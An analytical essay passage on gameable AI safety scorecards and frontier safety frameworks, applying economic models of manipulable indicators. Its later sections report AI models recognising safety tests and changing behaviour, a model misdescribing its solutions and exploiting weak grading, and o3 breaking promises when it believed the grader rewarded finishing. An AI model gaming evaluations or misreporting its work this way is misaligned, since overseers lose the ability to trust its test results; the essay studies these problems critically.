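Outside reviewers mostly complain that the companies' thresholds are too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, in numbers or words. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but think it leaves outsiders little to assess before a risk materialises.

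The reviewers for the AI Safety Index reached a similar view. They advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. According to the Future of Life Institute, they also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

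Vague wording can hide the fact that a threshold is set at the wrong level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and warned that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version of the framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

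Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for avoiding fixed tests. When it stopped specifying them in advance in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this, since a test chosen in advance had become useless by the time of the decision. Anthropic admits that, without fixed tests, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

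Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if, among other conditions, the rate of AI progress doubles and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. The company has revised this definition twice since February and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether steady progress should count if it would have slowed without AI's help. Anthropic decided that it shouldn't, because the threshold is meant to detect research that keeps speeding up.

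These are good reasons not to fix the tests in advance, but they don't justify keeping the tolerance for error vague. A company could choose new tests for every model and still publish the probability at which it will act, along with its estimate for each model. When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability, it might have meant a 2% chance or a 60% chance. If it had given a figure, outsiders could have weighed the decision against the consequences of being wrong, and after several models they could have checked how accurate the company's estimates were.

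## What happens when companies and models know how they are scored?

Dawes tested equal weights on people and objects that could not respond to the formula. The researchers added up the numbers after the psychiatric patients had filled in their questionnaires and the students had earned their grades, and the ellipses could not change shape to raise their values. Dawes knew of only four universities that used a linear model to select applicants, and those four used it only for initial screening. He defended college grades as a fair measure because they cover about three and a half years of a student's behaviour, which also makes them hard to fake. He did not discuss gaming, and his five comparisons don't show how well an equal-weight sum predicts when people try to raise their scores.

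AI companies can study how they are scored. The Future of Life Institute publishes definitions of its 37 indicators, keeps most of them the same from one edition to the next, and grades companies twice a year. A company therefore has months to work on items it knows will count.

### Buying the cheapest points

Suppose a new scorecard gives Cedar, one of the invented companies, up to ten points on each of four indicators and adds the four scores with equal weight. The costs and effects below are also invented.

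| Indicator | Cedar's score | Cost of one more point | Cut in Cedar's present risk per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys answered and codes signed | 3 | $0.1 million | None |
| Written safety policies | 4 | $0.2 million | 0.05% |
| Outside testing | 4 | $3 million | 3% |
| Protecting the model from theft | 2 | $10 million | 5% |

Cedar can get full marks on surveys and policies for $1.9 million. This doubles its total score from 13 to 26 but cuts its risk by only 0.3%. Gaining the same 13 points from testing (six points) and theft protection (seven) would cost $88 million and cut its risk by 53%.

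Under equal weights, Cedar has an incentive to spend on the wrong things, because every point counts the same however much it reduces risk. A million dollars buys ten points on surveys but only a third of a point on testing, even though testing reduces risk the most per dollar. If the weights matched the effects on risk, testing would raise Cedar's score the most per dollar, and Cedar would fund it first.

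The choice of weights therefore matters more when companies respond to their scores than it did for prediction. If the four indicators were strongly correlated, equal weights and risk-based weights would rank companies almost identically before anyone responded, but they would lead companies to spend their money very differently. Once some companies had raised their scores on the indicators that are cheapest to improve and others hadn't, the indicators would become less correlated, and the choice of weights would start to affect the ranking too.

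### How much should a gameable indicator count?

Economists have worked out how far to reduce the weight on an indicator that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, start with a single indicator:

observed value = true level + weight × gaming ability.

The more an indicator counts toward a score, the more people inflate it. This does damage when some people are better at gaming than others, because the designer can't tell whether a high score reflects good performance or skill at gaming. If everyone inflated the indicator by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount without losing any information.

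In their main example, true levels and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. Once the designer has subtracted the average inflation, the squared error, as a share of the variance in true levels, is

(1 − weight)² + weight⁴.

The left-hand term is the error from giving the data too little weight, and the right-hand term is the noise from gaming. A designer who expects no gaming chooses a weight of 1 and gets an error of 100%, no better than ignoring the data. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight as behaviour changes ends up at about 0.68, with an error of 32%. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 29%. Most of the gain comes from expecting some gaming, not from finding the exact weight.

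A designer has to keep the best weight, 0.59, even when new data seem to support a higher one. People game less at 0.59, so the data become more informative, and a new regression would give a weight of 0.74. Adopting that weight would increase gaming again.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several indicators. In its two-indicator example, both indicators are equally accurate before anyone games them, and equal weights are best if gaming ability also varies equally on both. The table shows solutions to Ball's equations for that case and for two cases in which gaming ability varies more on the second indicator. Errors are shares of the variance in true quality.

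| Variation in gaming ability, second indicator against first | Best ratio of weights, first to second | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights | Error using only the first indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 to 1 | 35.6% | 35.6% | 54.7% |
| Twice as large | 1.3 to 1 | 37.6% | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| Ten times as large | 3.2 to 1 | 45.4% | 60.1% | 54.7% |

Equal weights work well when some indicators are moderately easier to game than others, so the flat maximum still holds. When one indicator is ten times easier to game than the others, equal weights do worse than dropping that indicator. Scorecard builders therefore need to identify indicators that are very easy to game, but they don't need precise estimates for every indicator.

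These results rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. Both models assume that gaming is wasted effort that leaves true quality unchanged, and both cover only scores that add up the indicators. Ball also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, but a careless company may put more effort into appearances. Frankel and Kartik show that when the worst performers game the most and the gaming is mild, the best weight can be above 1, because gaming makes the real differences look smaller and the designer has to widen them again.

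The designer must also have enough influence for a change in weights to change behaviour. If companies care about several ratings, each rater has less reason to give up an item whose data look accurate, because companies will keep gaming it for the other ratings.

### Schools, hospitals and countries

In fields with older rankings, people have found ways to raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. Ball mentions law schools that hire their own graduates to move up the US News rankings, and hospitals that admit healthier patients to improve their scorecards. American consumers can raise their credit scores by spreading their spending over several cards, which makes them no less likely to default.

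Columbia University ranked second in US News's 2022 list of American universities. It had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), by the Columbia mathematician Michael Thaddeus, used class listings to estimate the share at 63% to 67%. Columbia later reported 57% and fell to 18th in the next ranking. The drop shows how much a high rank can depend on figures that the ranked institution supplies.

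A country that can influence the raters can also improve its rank without changing its laws or even its paperwork. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. A review found that irregular changes to the data had put China 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th. Investigators later described pressure on the index's staff from within the bank, and the bank closed the index in 2021.

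### Cheap and costly indicators in AI

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index concern voluntary cooperation, such as answering the institute's survey, signing the EU's code of practice or endorsing a statement on superintelligence. If reviewers weighed the ten equally, full credit on those five would add 0.36 points to a company's total, more than the 0.23 points between Z.ai in fifth place and xAI in seventh.

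Other indicators are harder to raise without doing the safety work they measure. A human uplift trial needs participants and months of preparation. Outside testing before release can delay a launch, and monitoring its own agents takes computing power that a company could use for something else.

An indicator is more likely to be valid if safer companies need less money or effort to score well on it. Frankel and Kartik note that under this condition, which economists call single crossing, scores can still reveal true quality even when companies try to raise them. Outside testing may meet the condition, because a company with a safe model can pass quickly, while a careless one has to find and fix the faults first. A signature doesn't meet it, because signing takes the same effort for both companies. Expense alone doesn't make an indicator valid, since a company can spend heavily on useless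 tests.

A scorecard item that is easy to satisfy can become harder to satisfy if someone enforces it. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories to the EU's code have to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a signature on the code than from one on a declaration that nobody checks.

### Promises that did not hold

A company can make a commitment with little effort before a rater scores it, and the harder work comes later, if the company has to act on it. A rating of written commitments also wouldn't change after a breach such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised model card, because the text stays the same.

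Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The index's ranking barely reflected the changes. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing, but the company's total fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 between the December and July editions. Improvements elsewhere may have offset a larger penalty.

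Some of the companies cite competition as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute reports that these calls all depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms.

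The companies have a point, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. However, none of them has committed to pause first, and the proposals don't say what would trigger a pause or who would decide. A pledge with these conditions may never require the company that made it to do anything.

Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because standards could slip across the industry. If each company allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market, the accepted risk almost doubles after seven such releases, even though no company goes far beyond its rivals.

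Some revisions are surely justified, as companies learn which tests and safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't easily distinguish these revisions from backsliding unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Raters could require such a log before giving credit for a revised commitment. This would put little burden on companies and would at least make a weakened promise visible.

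### Safety benchmarks that reward capability

A company can also raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present general capability gains as progress on safety.

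This is a serious problem for an equal-weight sum, because if four of its benchmarks mostly measure capability, the sum counts capability four times. For some risks, it may even count capability in the wrong direction, since a more capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail.

Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, and newer benchmarks test behaviour such as cheating more directly. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates, which may mean that they have become more honest, or only that they have become better at recognising tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers these rates.

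A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model's behaviour depends partly on whether it notices that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports that the model cheated much less when told that it was being tested, whereas its predecessor hardly changed. The model seemed almost entirely honest on the writer's own benchmark. But closer reading showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions, and it seemed to exploit weak grading about as often as an older Anthropic model did. The writer calls the results very tentative, but they show how an honesty benchmark can partly measure a capability, in this case the ability to recognise a trap.

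### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, so it doesn't depend on such tests alone. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

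Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted them substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

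A safety test partly measures how well a model guesses the test's purpose. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, the ranking would still be right if every model's test results differed from its real behaviour by the same amount. But the gap varies between models, so a lower score could mean that a model is less safe or that it misunderstood the question.

Models may also behave differently depending on how they think they are being scored. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of a version of o3, an older OpenAI model, from late in its training. In a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise, the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test of promise-keeping would therefore produce almost opposite results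 for this model, depending on what it believed about the scoring.

Evaluators can't reliably measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions it. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or recognized them without saying so. If a scorecard gave points for low voiced awareness, developers could raise their scores by training models not to mention tests, and evaluators would lose a useful warning sign.

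OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A bad result is still informative because it shows at least one situation in which the model misbehaves. A scorecard that gives good and bad results equal weight ignores this difference.

### When a score improves what it measures

A company can game a scorecard, but it can also raise its score by becoming safer, as many raters want it to. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) models this difference causally, so that people can change an outcome only by changing the features that cause it. A borrower who gets a better-paid job becomes more likely to repay a loan, so the lender should welcome the higher score. The AI equivalent would be a company that protects its model from theft because a scorecard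 gives points for doing so.

Frankel and Kartik accept that their advice can reverse when the designer wants people to raise the indicator for its own sake. The indicator should then get more weight than accuracy alone would justify. A builder therefore has to decide whether the scorecard is mainly meant to measure companies or to change their behavior. If it is meant to change their behavior, outside testing might deserve extra weight even if that made the ranking slightly less accurate.

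New York's ratings of heart surgeons and hospitals show that a score can do both good and harm. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the death rate after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% in three years. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that such ratings in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to choose healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Adjusting for illness did not remove the incentive to avoid sicker patients, because doctors can see signs of risk that the formula leaves out.

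The evidence that AI ratings improve behaviour is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said more than half of them now answer it, whereas almost none were interested at first. But Tegmark is judging his own organisation's work, and answering a survey is one of the easiest ways to respond. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Better evidence would be a company adopting a demanding practice soon after losing points for it, while similar companies that lost no points did not.

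A score can also push companies in a direction that some of them think is harmful. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which Mistral regards as a check on the power of a few companies. If Mistral is right, a company that restricted its models to get a better grade would make matters worse, even if it acted in good faith.

### What raters can do about gaming

Audits make false claims riskier, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors. A company that cares only about money will make a false claim unless

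chance of getting caught × penalty > money saved.

If Cedar can save $3 million by claiming a point of testing it didn't do, and auditors catch one false claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to deter it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter Cedar even if it were certain to be caught. Such fines might also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

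Auditors also need access to confidential information, and they may be lenient with a company that pays them. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about financial and other ties to their outside evaluators. This is a useful check, but it relies on the companies' own answers.

Rotating the items makes it harder to prepare for the score, but it also makes the score noisier. Suppose a rater publishes a pool of 40 yes-or-no items and draws ten at random for each edition. A company that has prepared for ten of the 40 will find, on average, only 2.5 of them in the draw. If a company meets half of the 40 items, its score will vary by about 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) from draw to draw, and the difference between its scores in two editions will vary by about 20. Companies scored on the same ten items can still be compared fairly well, but it becomes hard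 to tell whether any of them has improved.

For tests of models, the equivalent is a test that looks like ordinary work. TokenFeed's *OpenAI taught AI to fail in private before it fails in public* describes how OpenAI gives a new model real, anonymised conversations from earlier use and examines its replies. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, this method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time and revealed misbehaviour that standard tests had missed. But outside raters don't have those conversations, and sharing them could put users' privacy at risk, so only the developer may be able to run the most realistic tests.

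Raters can also score verified outcomes instead of policies. For example, they could count how many reported flaws a company fixed within 90 days, instead of giving points for the size of its reward for reporting them. If raters asked the people who reported the flaws to confirm the fixes, a company would need those people's cooperation to fake the result. However, results arrive slowly, and for the worst harms they don't arrive at all. Companies also control much of the record and could reject difficult reports to improve their fix rate, much as hospitals can turn away the sickest patients.

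A company can't aim at a formula it doesn't know, so withholding the weights may reduce gaming. Frankel and Kartik cite other researchers who found that random rewards can have this effect, but in Ball's model a random linear score can't do better than the best fixed one. Withholding the weights would also do little in Cedar's case. Policies are 15 times cheaper per point than testing, so Cedar would still start with them unless it expected testing to carry more than 15 times the weight. Secret weights also stop outsiders from checking the arithmetic, and the ability to check it is one of the main attractions of a simple scorecard.

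Publishing the individual indicators also has a drawback in Ball's model. Readers who can see a gameable item are tempted to restore the weight the designer removed, which gives companies a reason to game it again. To prevent this, the designer would have to publish only the total. That seems worse for AI ratings, because there is no record of outcomes and anyone who wants to criticise a score has to rely mostly on the published details.

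A simpler remedy is to stop giving separate points for items that are easy to satisfy. A rater could credit a whistleblowing policy only when there is evidence that employees have used it safely, or use the lower of the company's scores for its policy and its record. Cedar's rewritten policies would then earn nothing by themselves. This would also penalize companies with good policies whose employees have had nothing to report, because those companies would have no record.
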